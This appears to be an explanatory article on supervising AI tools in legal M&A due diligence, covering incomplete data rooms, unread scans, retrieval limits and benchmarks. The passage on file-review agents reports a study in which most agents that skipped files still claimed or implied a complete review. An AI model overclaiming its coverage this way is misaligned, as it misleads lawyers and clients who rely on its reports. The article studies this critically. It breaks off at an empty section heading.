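# Supervising AI in Legal Due Diligence: What Lawyers' Professional Duties Require When the Documents Are Incomplete

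## What is legal due diligence, and which parts of it are given to AI?

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer or lender makes of a company before putting money into it. Accountants examine the company's finances and other advisers study its market. Lawyers read its contracts, corporate records, leases, licences and court papers to learn what it owns, what it owes and what might go wrong when its ownership changes. Most of this work is done for mergers and acquisitions (M&A), the buying and combining of companies, and most of it has always been reading.

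Law firms now give much of that reading to AI systems, but they remain responsible for the result. A lawyer supervising such a system can find misreadings by comparing its answers with the documents it read, but this comparison will not reveal that a document was never supplied.

A buyer investigates a company because the seller knows it better. Whoever buys all the shares gets the company with its debts, lawsuits and bad contracts. The parties usually settle on a proposed price before the detailed investigation starts, so a bad discovery can lower the price, as Savare, Sterba and Lewin explain in *M&A due diligence* (2020), a primer on purchases from private sellers.

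The buyer's lawyers investigate, with help from specialists in tax, employment, intellectual property, real estate and the environment. The seller's lawyers supply documents and answer questions, and an investment bank often runs the sale for the seller. The lender financing the purchase and the buyer's insurer also read the buyer's findings, although the buyer's lawyers do not act for them. The insurer agrees to pay the buyer if the seller's statements about the company turn out to be false.

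### From request list to purchase agreement

The two sides first sign a letter of intent, which sets out the proposed terms and a timetable for the investigation and usually bars the seller from talking to other buyers for a while. The buyer's lawyers then send a request list, and the seller places documents in a data room, an online store for the buyer's advisers. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, points out that the checklist behind the request list determines what goes into the data room and later gives reviewers the headings under which they sort their findings. If the checklist omits an item, the buyer's team may therefore neither request it nor look for it during review.

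Large firms keep standard request lists. Savare and colleagues advise tailoring them to the deal, using the seller's presentation to buyers, its website and other public information. Lawyers also limit their requests. Bloomberg Law, a legal information service, discusses two common limits alongside its sample request letter: a five-year cut-off and a materiality standard, which leaves out whatever is too small to matter.

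The data room often opens before the request list arrives, and it fills up as the seller responds. On a large deal, Savare and colleagues recommend an annotated index that assigns each folder to a named part of the team. They warn that important documents may go unread without one. Calls with the company's managers fill some of the gaps, because the buyer can ask the seller to confirm facts for which no document has turned up.

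The lawyers then write a due diligence memorandum. At a minimum it covers the red flags, meaning problems serious enough to affect the deal. It generally also summarises what the lawyers did and disclaims responsibility for areas they did not examine. The buyer often sees several drafts, while lenders and insurers get the final version and question the lawyers about it by phone.

What the lawyers learn also shapes the purchase agreement. In the agreement, the seller makes representations and warranties, which are statements of fact about the company that the seller promises are true. A seller might state that the company is not in breach of any material contract and that the buyer has received complete copies of all such contracts. Attached disclosure schedules list the exceptions. If an unlisted exception comes to light later, the buyer may have a claim against the seller or an insurer,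 within the limits the parties negotiated. The lawyers still need to read the documents, because insurers usually refuse to cover a statement when they judge the buyer's investigation of it inadequate, and compensation does not bring back a lost supplier.

### Change-of-control clauses

A change-of-control clause gives one party to a contract certain rights when the other party gets a new owner. For example, a clause might read: "If any person acquires more than half of the Customer's shares, the Supplier may end this agreement on thirty days' notice." Other versions require the supplier's consent to the sale or make a loan due immediately. Buying a company can trigger the clause, so the buyer may lose a contract that the company held. A buyer who knows of the clause in time can ask the supplier for a written waiver, refuse to close without one, or pay less.

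Lawyers also look for anti-assignment clauses, which forbid a party to transfer the contract without consent. These clauses matter most when a buyer purchases a company's assets, including its contracts, rather than the company itself. In a share purchase, the company stays a party to its contracts and only its owner changes, so change-of-control clauses are usually the greater risk.

Software is well suited to finding clauses of this kind because the reviewer asks the same question of every contract, but the answer may be on any page or in an amendment signed years later. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) names change-of-control and assignment clauses as the typical targets of AI contract review, which it describes as one of the earliest and most widely adopted uses of AI in M&A.

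### What the tools do

In AI review, an AI system reads, sorts, extracts from or summarises the documents in place of a first human reading. The review starts with ingestion, in which the software loads the files and turns them into text it can process. A contract saved from a word processor already contains its text, but a scanned contract is an image, so the software must first recognise the letters in it. If that fails, the later steps have little or no text to work on.

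The system then sorts the files by type and answers a set of questions about each contract, such as when it ends, whether the other side can terminate it, and on what event. Some tools pass the whole document to a language model, while others first search for passages that look relevant and pass on only those. The answers go into a table, commonly with a row for each contract and a column for each question, and each answer links to the passage it is based on. The tool then compares the answers with the lawyers' checklist, marks the exceptions and drafts the red-flag report.

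Harvey's *How AI is Changing Data Room Due Diligence in M&A* (2026) describes a five-day schedule. The deal team uploads the documents on the first day, and the software extracts clauses in bulk on the second and third. Senior lawyers review the exceptions on days three and four, opening each cited passage to confirm or reclassify the finding. On the fifth day the team turns the confirmed findings into negotiating points. The senior lawyers' review is an output check, a comparison of what the AI reported with the documents it read.

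That timetable comes from a vendor, but law firms report similar speeds. Foley's *What Cross-Border M&A Teaches About the Limits of Legal AI*, published in June 2026, says a well-directed model does in an afternoon what took a team of junior lawyers two weeks. According to *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026), the firm is building a tool with OpenAI that should follow the steps its lawyers take in a data room and produce issue-level reports in hours. The firm has not said when it will start using the tool. The newest systems are agents, which carry out a chain of steps without an instruction for each. Baker Donelson's *The Deal Team's New Colleague* mentions agents that check customer contracts against the revenue figures the seller disclosed, or trace the ownership of a patent through recorded transfers.

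Some tools also detect gaps. Montrose and Semsarieh's *AI-enabled deal rooms, generative platforms speed due diligence* gives an illustration in which the software finds two contracts without signature pages and an addendum with parts blacked out, and the buyer's team follows up with questions to the seller. All three defects are visible in files that are in the deal room.

Sellers also use AI. *AI in deals* (Sekhon, 2026) describes them using it to organise the data room, search company records for documents that answer a request, and flag requests that may have no matching documents. Fasken's *The AI Due Diligence Dilemma* adds that AI drafts both the buyer's questions and the seller's answers, and warns sellers that a wrong answer can make them liable. A buyer's AI may therefore be reading documents that another AI helped to assemble.

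People still do the work before and after the review itself. Foley divides diligence into scoping (deciding what to examine), issue identification, and remediation (deciding what the findings mean and what to do about them), and argues that AI has made only issue identification cheap. In Foley's illustrative example, a loosely scoped review returns 500 findings, of which perhaps 50 matter. Too narrow an instruction can instead leave out important issues. Sekhon, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, recounts a hostile takeover bid in which an AI system quickly wrote a memorandum on the main issues but omitted important takeover-defence laws until a lawyer asked about them. Baker Donelson, otherwise enthusiastic, says that generative AI can give incomplete results when prompts are complex or the set of documents is large, and that where a deal demands certainty, as in preparing schedules,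 checking may cancel out the time saved.

### How widely deal teams use them

Reliable figures on AI use in due diligence are scarce, partly because the surveys closest to deal work come from companies that sell software for it. Datasite, a data-room provider, commissioned a survey of 1,000 senior dealmakers in 27 countries in March 2026. PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026) reports that half of them used AI regularly in due diligence or had fully embedded it, and 4% did not use it at all. The respondents included investors, accountants and company executives as well as lawyers.

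*AI in M&A Dealmaking*, a study by the competitor SS&C Intralinks, reports results for law firms separately. Reuters Insights surveyed 400 deal professionals for it in early 2026, including 80 at law firms. Across the whole sample, 61% used AI to review documents in diligence. Among law-firm respondents, 39% said AI was fully integrated across most stages of a deal and another 48% said it was integrated in some stages, which put law firms well behind investment banks and advisory firms. In the full sample, more than two-thirds of partners and other leaders considered AI fully integrated, compared with 29% of associates and analysts. The junior staff's estimate may be more accurate because they do much of the reading.

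Legal publishers' surveys of lawyers in general suggest that AI use is common. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology in detail used legal AI tools in 2025, though firms could choose which questions to answer. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of lawyers at firms used AI at least once a week and that contract review was among the fast-growing uses. The closest figure to a count of deals comes from an older survey, reported in Legal Futures' *Proportion of law firms using GenAI almost doubles*. The software company Litera surveyed 300 lawyers in 2025 with an American Bar Association subcommittee and found that just over half of M&A engagements involved AI-based technology, a label broad enough to cover contract-search software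 that predates today's models.

A deal team at a large firm in 2026 probably has access to such a tool, and perhaps about half of teams use one routinely. The figures count users, so they don't show how many of the documents in a deal a lawyer still reads.

### Discipline, malpractice and sanctions

The supervising lawyer is responsible for the document review, whether a junior colleague or a machine did it. The lawyer can be held accountable in three ways, before different bodies and on different questions.

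Professional discipline concerns the lawyer's licence. In the United States, each state has a disciplinary authority, usually under its highest court, which can penalise lawyers for breaking a rule of conduct, such as the duties to be competent and to supervise delegated work. Penalties range from a private reprimand to disbarment. A lawyer can be disciplined even if the client lost no money.

In a malpractice claim, the client sues the lawyer for money. The client has to show that the lawyer took less care than a reasonably competent lawyer would have taken, and that this caused a loss. After an acquisition, causation can be hard to prove because the buyer must show that, had it known the missing fact, it would have paid less, won better terms or stayed out of the deal. In Law360's survey, lawyers at firms ranked malpractice claims second among their worries about AI, behind wrong answers.

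Judges can sanction lawyers for conduct in cases before them, for example by fining them or ordering them to pay the other side's costs. Much of the publicity about lawyers and AI concerns court filings that cite cases the AI invented. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York deal firm, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for filing documents full of errors, as Bloomberg Law notes. Due diligence rarely leads to court sanctions because its product is a private memorandum, which no judge sees unless the deal later ends in litigation. A contract term missed in due diligence may surface only when somebody uses it against the buyer, whereas an opposing lawyer can discover an invented case in minutes.

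### A data room with 4,000 files

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer wants to purchase all the shares of a manufacturer, and the seller opens a data room with 4,000 files. The buyer's lawyers load all of them into an AI review tool and ask, among other things, whether any material contract contains a change-of-control clause. The tool reads 3,880 of the files. The other 120 are scans that it cannot turn into text, and nobody on the buyer's side knows what they contain.

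The manufacturer depends on one main supply contract, which it and the supplier have amended four times. The third amendment, which the seller never uploaded, lets the supplier terminate on a change of control. The fourth is in the data room, in readable form, and mentions the third.

The AI reports that no material contract has a change-of-control clause. That is correct for the 3,880 files it read, and a lawyer who checks every passage the report cites will find no mistake. If the buyer relies on the report and closes, the supplier may end the contract, and the buyer will have missed the chance to ask for a waiver before closing. The only sign of this risk in the readable files is that the fourth amendment mentions a document that is not among them.

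## How can an AI review fail because of what it was never given?

In the manufacturer's deal, the AI lacked the third amendment because the seller had not uploaded it, and it lacked the text of 120 scans because the software could not read them. Both are examples of incomplete input, meaning documents or instructions that lack something the review needs. Input can also be incomplete because the buyer's lawyers never requested a document, the software did not find the right passage, or the checklist left out a question. The table follows a document through the deal and shows who controls each gap.

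| Where the gap arises | Who controls it | Trace it leaves | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never requested | Buyer's lawyers | Usually none in the data room | Comparing the request list with public information and with what managers say about the business |
| Requested, not disclosed | Seller | An unanswered request, or a mention in another document | Matching the data room to the request list and following up references |
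| Uploaded, not ingested | The vendor sets the limits; the buyer's team loads the files | Usually an error log, sometimes nothing | Comparing the data room's index with the files that yielded text |
| Ingested, not retrieved or joined | The vendor designs the search; the buyer's lawyers choose the tool and the question | A record of the passages used, if the tool keeps one | Putting the question to each contract together with its amendments |
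| Read, but nobody asked | Buyer's lawyers | The clause is in the text, but no answer covers it | A lawyer reading the main contracts without a checklist |

### Documents that never reach the data room

An AI review can miss a problem because the buyer's request list was too narrow, as in an example from Foley & Lardner's article on cross-border deals. A modest software company may have engineers in a dozen countries, many of which, unlike the United States, do not automatically give an employer ownership of what its employees create. The buyer therefore needs to see the agreements in which foreign engineers assign their work to the company. If the request list covers only American staff, the seller can answer every item in full and the AI will find nothing wrong. The firm points out that a model can flag an assignment clause but will not identify the missing clause for a contractor in Bangalore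 as the one that matters.

A seller may also fail to supply what the buyer did request. It may have lost the document, overlooked it, or put it in a folder that the reviewer has no permission to open. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests the last of these problems using invented documents. In one task, an adviser's memo and a data-room update both describe a target's liabilities as manageable, so a reader of those papers would reasonably recommend proceeding with caution. But a restricted annex discloses an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The only warning the reader can see is a line in a tracking document saying that restricted folders are excluded.

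Software can follow up on traces like that one. Thomson Reuters' *Dealroom Hygiene Analysis and Document Review* describes a tool that matches the data room against the request list, flags documents that other files mention but nobody uploaded, and drafts an email asking the seller for them. It should catch the manufacturer's third amendment, because the fourth mentions it, but it cannot catch a document that is neither on the request list nor mentioned in any other file.

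Ownership records allow a stricter test for missing documents. *Does It Tie Out?* (Colombo, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2025) examined the data rooms of four start-ups raising venture capital. Lawyers on such deals take the capitalization table, a list of who holds which shares and options, and look for the agreement and board approval behind each line. A missing document leaves a line without support. Missing information and missing approvals remained among the most common defects in the more mature companies. Contracts rarely come with such a complete list, but payment records can partly replace one, since a supplier that receives large sums every month probably has a contract.

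### Files that do not become text

Ingestion fails when optical character recognition (OCR) cannot read a scan. Harvey's upload guide lists other obstacles: password protection, empty files, spreadsheets with more than two million cells, and PDFs of more than 10,000 pages that need text extraction. The software also processes only the attachments to the latest message in an email thread, so it misses a side letter attached to an earlier message. According to Harvey's *Vault Error Troubleshooting Guide*, a log names each file that failed to upload and the likely reason, so anyone who reads the log can identify those files.

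An AI review tool may skip a document without recording an error. Relativity, whose software litigators use to search and review documents, offers a question-answering tool called Assist. According to Relativity's *Frequently asked questions*, Assist skips any document with more than five megabytes of extracted text and does not list it among the errors. Another Relativity product, aiR Review, accepts documents with up to 300 kilobytes of text, or roughly 50,000 words. However, according to Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project*, many documents above half that size will return errors and no result. A long loan agreement with its schedules can be that large, so the limit may exclude a very important contract.

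Quality statistics can hide unreadable files. Relativity reports an error rate, which it explains as "How many documents aren't being read at all?" But according to Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found, excludes those documents. If the manufacturer's lawyers tested all 4,000 files this way, the 120 unreadable scans would produce an error rate of 3%, but recall could still be 100%.

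A file can also load successfully but lose part of its meaning, because conversion software generally keeps a document's words but may drop what the author expressed through formatting. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract whose parties had struck out "ninety (90)" days and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with sixty days and $2,000. OCR recognised every character but dropped the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors.

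Word files have similar problems. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) examined 28 tracked changes, the edits a word processor records while people negotiate a text. Plain-text conversion lost the value altogether in 16 cases and kept only the superseded value in three. On eight questions about footnotes from a Microsoft test set, the four existing conversion methods all scored zero. None of the converters reported missing content. A lawyer can find such losses by opening the original page, but not by reading the extracted text, which contains the same error.

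### Passages that the search leaves behind

Tools that search for relevant passages instead of reading each contract in full use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits every document into passages, often called chunks, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It converts the lawyer's question in the same way and gives the language model only the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The model then answers without the rest of the data room.

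Splitting a document into passages separates each passage from its context. The model may receive a sentence such as "The Supplier may terminate in the circumstances described in Section 14.2" without Section 14.2 or the page that names the parties. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem in 362 confidentiality agreements split into 500-character passages. More than 95% of the passages their standard system retrieved came from the wrong agreement, probably because such agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates. Adding a short summary of the document to the start of each passage reduced the error considerably. A company's standard customer contracts may be just as alike.

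An AI review can also miss contracts because the tool gives the model too few passages. If thirty contracts contain a change-of-control clause, each in its own passage, and the tool gives the model only ten passages, the answer can identify at most ten of the contracts. Relativity tells users that Assist aims to answer the question, not to list every related document. In experiments reported in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), on questions that require every matching item, giving the model more passages brought in more of the relevant text but did little to improve the accuracy of the answers.

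Questions that combine facts from different places are harder still. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that, for questions joining two facts in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), a system had to retrieve 890 passages before every question had all its evidence. Typical systems retrieve five or ten. Relying on retrieved passages can do much less harm within a single document. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), models doing calculations from credit card agreements were 75.5% accurate with the full agreement and 72.9% accurate with eight retrieved passages.

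A tool that puts the same question to every contract avoids the limit on passages, but it may still treat a master agreement and its amendments as unrelated files. Colombo and colleagues found that the chain of amendments in real data rooms is rarely explicit. File names are misleading, drafts sit beside signed copies, and a single PDF may contain an agreement, several amendments and the exhibits. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025), a collection of company contracts, labels amendments, joinders (which add a party) and terminations separately because they may not contain the full terms of the original. A table that shows "no change-of-control clause" for a master agreement may therefore be correct for that file but miss a clause added by an amendment.

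The problem gets worse as amendments accumulate. The manufacturer's supply contract consists of the original and four amendments. Even if all five documents are in the data room, a system that has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, will find all five only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Agents have a different weakness because they decide for themselves what to open next. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes a synthetic data room that Harvey built for testing, with more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens. No current agent can hold that much text at once, and Pereyra observes that the leading models tend to search by keyword and read selectively. An agent that searches for "change of control" may miss a clause about "any transfer of a majority of the voting shares".

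### Questions that nobody asked

A review can also fail on a contract that the AI has read in full. Suppose a clause lets the manufacturer's supplier raise its prices if annual orders fall below a certain volume, and the buyer plans to move a third of production to its own plant. The clause has nothing to do with a change of control, and the seller had no reason to mention it because its orders never fell below that volume. The clause will not appear in the table of answers unless the checklist includes minimum volumes, and only somebody who knows the buyer's plans would think to include them.

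The buyer's lawyers control the checklist, although the vendor may limit its size. Relativity, for example, caps the combined instructions for aiR Review at 15,000 characters. The checklist should also cover the needs of other parties, such as lenders. Foley & Lardner notes that lenders have their own requirements for guarantees and share pledges, which surface when the buyer arranges the financing unless its lawyers anticipated them.

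### Why opening the source is not enough

A lawyer can catch an invented or misread clause by checking the AI's output against the source it cites. Koley Jessen's *Balancing AI Efficiency with Human Judgment in M&A Due Diligence* describes an AI tool that reported a property sale as tax-compliant based on a tax declaration that did not exist. An auditor discovered a $1.5 million liability after the deal closed. The law firm names neither the parties nor a source for the story, but checking the output would catch this kind of error, because anyone who looked for the declaration would have failed to find it.

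A clause that the AI overlooked in a contract it did read is harder to catch. The AI reports and cites nothing for that clause, so a lawyer who opens only the cited passages will not see it. A lawyer can still find it by reading some of the contracts for which the AI reported nothing. In another of Koley Jessen's examples, a lawyer later caught a change-of-control clause that the AI's summary of a supplier contract had missed.

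Rereading the data room will not turn up a document that is missing from it. Auditors face the same problem. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, warns that "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables". An auditor can write to every customer in the ledger to ask whether it owes the recorded amount, but a customer missing from the ledger will get no letter. To find that customer, the auditor has to start from something outside the ledger, such as shipping records.

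The equivalent in due diligence is a completeness check, which compares the documents the AI read with those that should exist. The check needs evidence from outside the review, such as the request list, the capitalization table, payment records or references in other contracts, and it can detect only the gaps that this evidence reveals.

### What "none found" can mean

An AI review may report that it found no change-of-control clause because none exists, because the seller did not supply the contract that contains one, or because the software failed to read the file or retrieve the passage. The report reads the same in each case. Colombo and colleagues write that when a system must show that evidence does not exist, retrieval failure is "often indistinguishable from actual absence". Common automatic measures of answer quality do not solve this problem because, as *Re:CAP* (2026) explains,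 they test whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text and cannot detect what the search missed.

A report of "none found" is more reassuring when the review was more likely to find the clause if it existed. Suppose a lawyer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the supply contract has a change-of-control clause, and the tool never reports a clause that is not there. If the review would catch an existing clause 97% of the time, a report of "none found" lowers that probability to about 0.7%. If there is a 30% chance that the decisive amendment is missing or unread, the same report lowers it only to about 7%. This difference comes entirely from the documents, so a better language model would not remove it.

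A more useful report would identify the missing evidence and the conclusions it affects. Tallam's benchmark scores systems on this kind of gap report. For the manufacturer, it might read: "We found no change-of-control clause in the 3,880 files we could read. We could not read 120 files. The fourth amendment to the supply contract refers to a third amendment, which is not in the data room, so we cannot confirm the supplier's termination rights."

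### Would human reviewers do any better?

Junior lawyers work from the same request list and in the same data room, so they too lack whatever the buyer did not request or the seller did not disclose. They also skip documents. In an article on red-flag reports, Harvey describes the old choice between reading every page and missing the deadline, and reading a sample and hoping the rest contains no problems. Colombo and colleagues counted nearly 8,000 steps in checking one company's ownership records, and a tired person will make mistakes in work like that. Software that reads every legible file and lists every reference to an absent document could well do better than a human team at finding gaps.

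AI can make missing documents harder to notice because it shortens the review. When associates spent weeks reading, the seller kept adding documents and answering questions in the meantime. A five-day AI review can end before the last batch arrives. The time saved helps if the team uses it to pursue missing documents and rerun the review on late uploads, but it is a disadvantage if the parties simply sign sooner.

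Fluent summaries also remove a warning that the review is incomplete. An associate who cannot open a file knows it and will probably tell somebody, and a memorandum by several people tends to show which folders nobody reviewed. An AI-generated table looks equally finished whether it draws on all the documents or only most of them. An article from Bloomberg Government cautions deal lawyers against "mistaking fluency for accuracy", and they can just as easily mistake a fluent report for a complete one.

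The most serious change may be that no one reads the contracts in which the software finds no exceptions. An associate who opens the fourth amendment to look for termination rights will also read its first paragraph, which refers to "the Agreement, as amended by Amendment No. 3", and may ask where that amendment is. Software that checks only for a change-of-control clause will correctly find none and go on to the next file. Harvey presents it as a benefit that lawyers can go straight to the contracts with exceptions instead of opening hundreds of agreements.

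A team can compensate by giving the software the associate's question. If the review table had a column listing the other documents each file mentions, the row for the fourth amendment would list the third, and checking that column against the data room's index would show that the third was missing.

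## How accurate are AI review and the lawyers who check it?

AI systems read individual contracts about as accurately as lawyers do, and much faster. They are less reliable at completing a whole assignment without omissions, and worse still at noticing what is missing. Lawyers who check the answers improve them, but only slightly in the best experiment. Nearly all this evidence comes from tests in which the reviewer had every document the task required.

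### Reading single documents

The *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) compared four legal AI products, from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Vecflow and Harvey, with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, graded the answers blind against model answers using its own automated system, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). As a group, the AI tools beat the lawyers at extracting data, analysing documents and finding information in them. According to a summary on the website Xira, the lawyers won two tasks. They scored 79.7% on redlining, or marking changes in a contract, and 70.1% on research in the American securities regulator's database of company filings. The tools worked six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

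LexisNexis withdrew from the sections that Vals published, so the scores cover only the vendors that stayed in. The models tested are nearly two years old, and current tools probably read documents better. In 2025, a successor study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, tested lawyers, three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI systems matched or beat the lawyers, but legal research is a small part of due diligence.

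A more dangerous error in due diligence is to report that a contract has no relevant clause when it does. In *ContractEval* (2025), some small open models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, made this error in 25% to 28% of cases, while the even smaller Gemma 3 4B never did. Gemma's result may overstate its accuracy, because a model that always quotes something can never make this error. Law firms use much stronger models, but they could still ask vendors for this error rate.

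There are few results from real data rooms. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes a review system that researchers built with the German law firm GÖRG and tested on 76 documents from one acquisition and 73 from another. The system had to assign each document to one of 72 types. With GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode, its first choice was right for 98.1% of the documents in one data room and 95.2% in the other, and without that mode the figures were 84.2% and 90.4%. A wrong type can cause further errors because the type determines which questions the system then applies to the document. If the system files an amendment as correspondence and no lawyer corrects the label, it may never check that document for a change-of-control clause.

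An expert also checked 41 answers that the system had extracted from the documents, and all 41 were correct. The test cannot rule out an error rate of 7%, though, because a system with that rate would still get all 41 right about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). Hübers and colleagues call the sample too small for a robust estimate.

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports a larger test from litigation. It compared the decisions of Relativity's aiR for Review with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. The software found 89% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents it marked relevant were relevant (its precision). It was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue. Because the study measured the software against human decisions, some of its apparent errors may be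 the reviewers' mistakes. Missing 11% of the relevant documents may do little harm in a lawsuit, where many of them repeat one another, but in an acquisition the missing 11% could include the main supply contract.

### Completing a whole assignment

A deal lawyer has to find the clauses, work out how they interact and tell the client what to do. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a set of 1,250 such assignments in 24 areas of practice. In one, an agent receives the data room for the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions, which includes eight material contracts. The agent must find the change-of-control provisions, assess the risk and write a memorandum for the deal team and the board.

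AI graders check the memorandum against 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine planted issues. One criterion requires it to report that a licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. The agent completes the task only if the memorandum meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, because either of the missing two could change the price.

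By that standard, current agents usually fall short. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) is a leaderboard based on 120 unpublished tasks. On 19 November 2026, its best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. On corporate M&A tasks it met 97.3% of the criteria, which would leave one or two unmet in an assignment with 57 criteria. The overall score does not show whether an unmet criterion was, for example, an overlooked clause or a missing timeline of consents.

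Gemini's misses seem to cluster, so that some memoranda are complete and others have several gaps. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the private tasks are similar and misses fell at random, a system that met 96.3% of the criteria would complete only about 10% of tasks (0.963⁶⁰), but Gemini completed 27%. Because of this clustering, a lawyer who reads one excellent memorandum learns less about the next one than the average score suggests.

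Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses the same kind of task but gives no credit for a memorandum with a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader about something substantive. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, completed 20.8% of tasks and made about three such errors per hundred tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, compared with Astra's 94.4%, but averaged 1.68 such errors per task. A firm choosing a tool needs both the share of criteria met and the hallucination rate, because a system that omits less may still invent more.

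Both leaderboards rank only AI systems, so they do not show how often an experienced associate would meet every criterion. A 27% pass rate may look less poor compared with an associate's.

### Files that agents leave unread

Some omissions occur because the agent never opened the file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review assignments, including a security audit, a planning brief and a check of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough for the model to hold at once. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

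The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of those 774 incomplete reviews, 409 ended with an explicit claim that the review was complete and another 213 gave no sign of the gap, so 80.4% misled the user. Even the most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, opened every file in only 47% of its runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

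None of the files were legal documents, and newer models have appeared since. Still, a data room is a harder case, because 4,000 files will not fit into a model's working memory. *AGORA* (2026), a test of agents on workplace archives, also found that skipping a required document was among the main types of error for nearly all models. An unread file has the same effect as one the seller withheld, although the buyer's lawyers could have opened it.

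The finding applies less to software that applies fixed questions to every contract, because there the program, not the model, decides which files to open. For agents, it means that a statement such as "I reviewed all documents in the data room" is poor evidence of coverage. The agents' software records which files they open, and that record is much better evidence. Smyth and colleagues used it for their measurements.

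### Noticing what is absent from a text

A review system could in principle notice when something is missing from the documents it reviews. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of this skill. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

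Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a single figure that is high only when both recall and precision are high. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The researchers suggest that deletions are harder to find because these models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Inserting a marker where each line had been raised scores by 35.7% on average.

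Vendors have since replaced all 14 models, and a modern agent could solve the task by running an ordinary file-comparison program. The same method works in due diligence when the lawyer has two versions of a contract, but not when there is no complete version to compare.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) later studied that harder situation in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and asked AI judges, models that check other models' work, to score each note against the transcript. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. The eight judge designs tested scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

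Making the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note clearly helped, while rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem. The most sensitive version of this method still missed most of the omissions. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

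On this evidence, a law firm will gain little by asking a second AI system the open question of whether the first one's due diligence report left anything out. The second system needs a list, such as the checklist or the names of the main suppliers, and should look for each item separately.

But the list can be incomplete, and then it can do harm. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used the index of internet technical standards, which records when one document replaces another. They gave AI judges a record of replacements and answers that cited replaced documents, then asked whether the citations were still in force. For 24 of the replacements, they deleted the entry from the record. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

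| AI judge | Caught with the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could usually tell from the texts that one document had replaced another, but when given the record, they relied on it over the texts. Telling them that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost detections for the three larger models, but false alarms rose again. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost detections.

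A seller's index of contracts is a record of this kind. Suppose the index for the manufacturer's supply contract lists the original agreement and amendments one, two and four. A model that reads a reference to amendment three in amendment four might flag amendment three as missing. If the same model is given the index as the official list, it might accept that there are only three amendments. The experiment used technical standards and somewhat older models, so the size of the effect in a data room is uncertain. Warning the tool that the seller's index may be incomplete takes almost no effort, though it produces some extra false alarms.

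### Documents missing from the set

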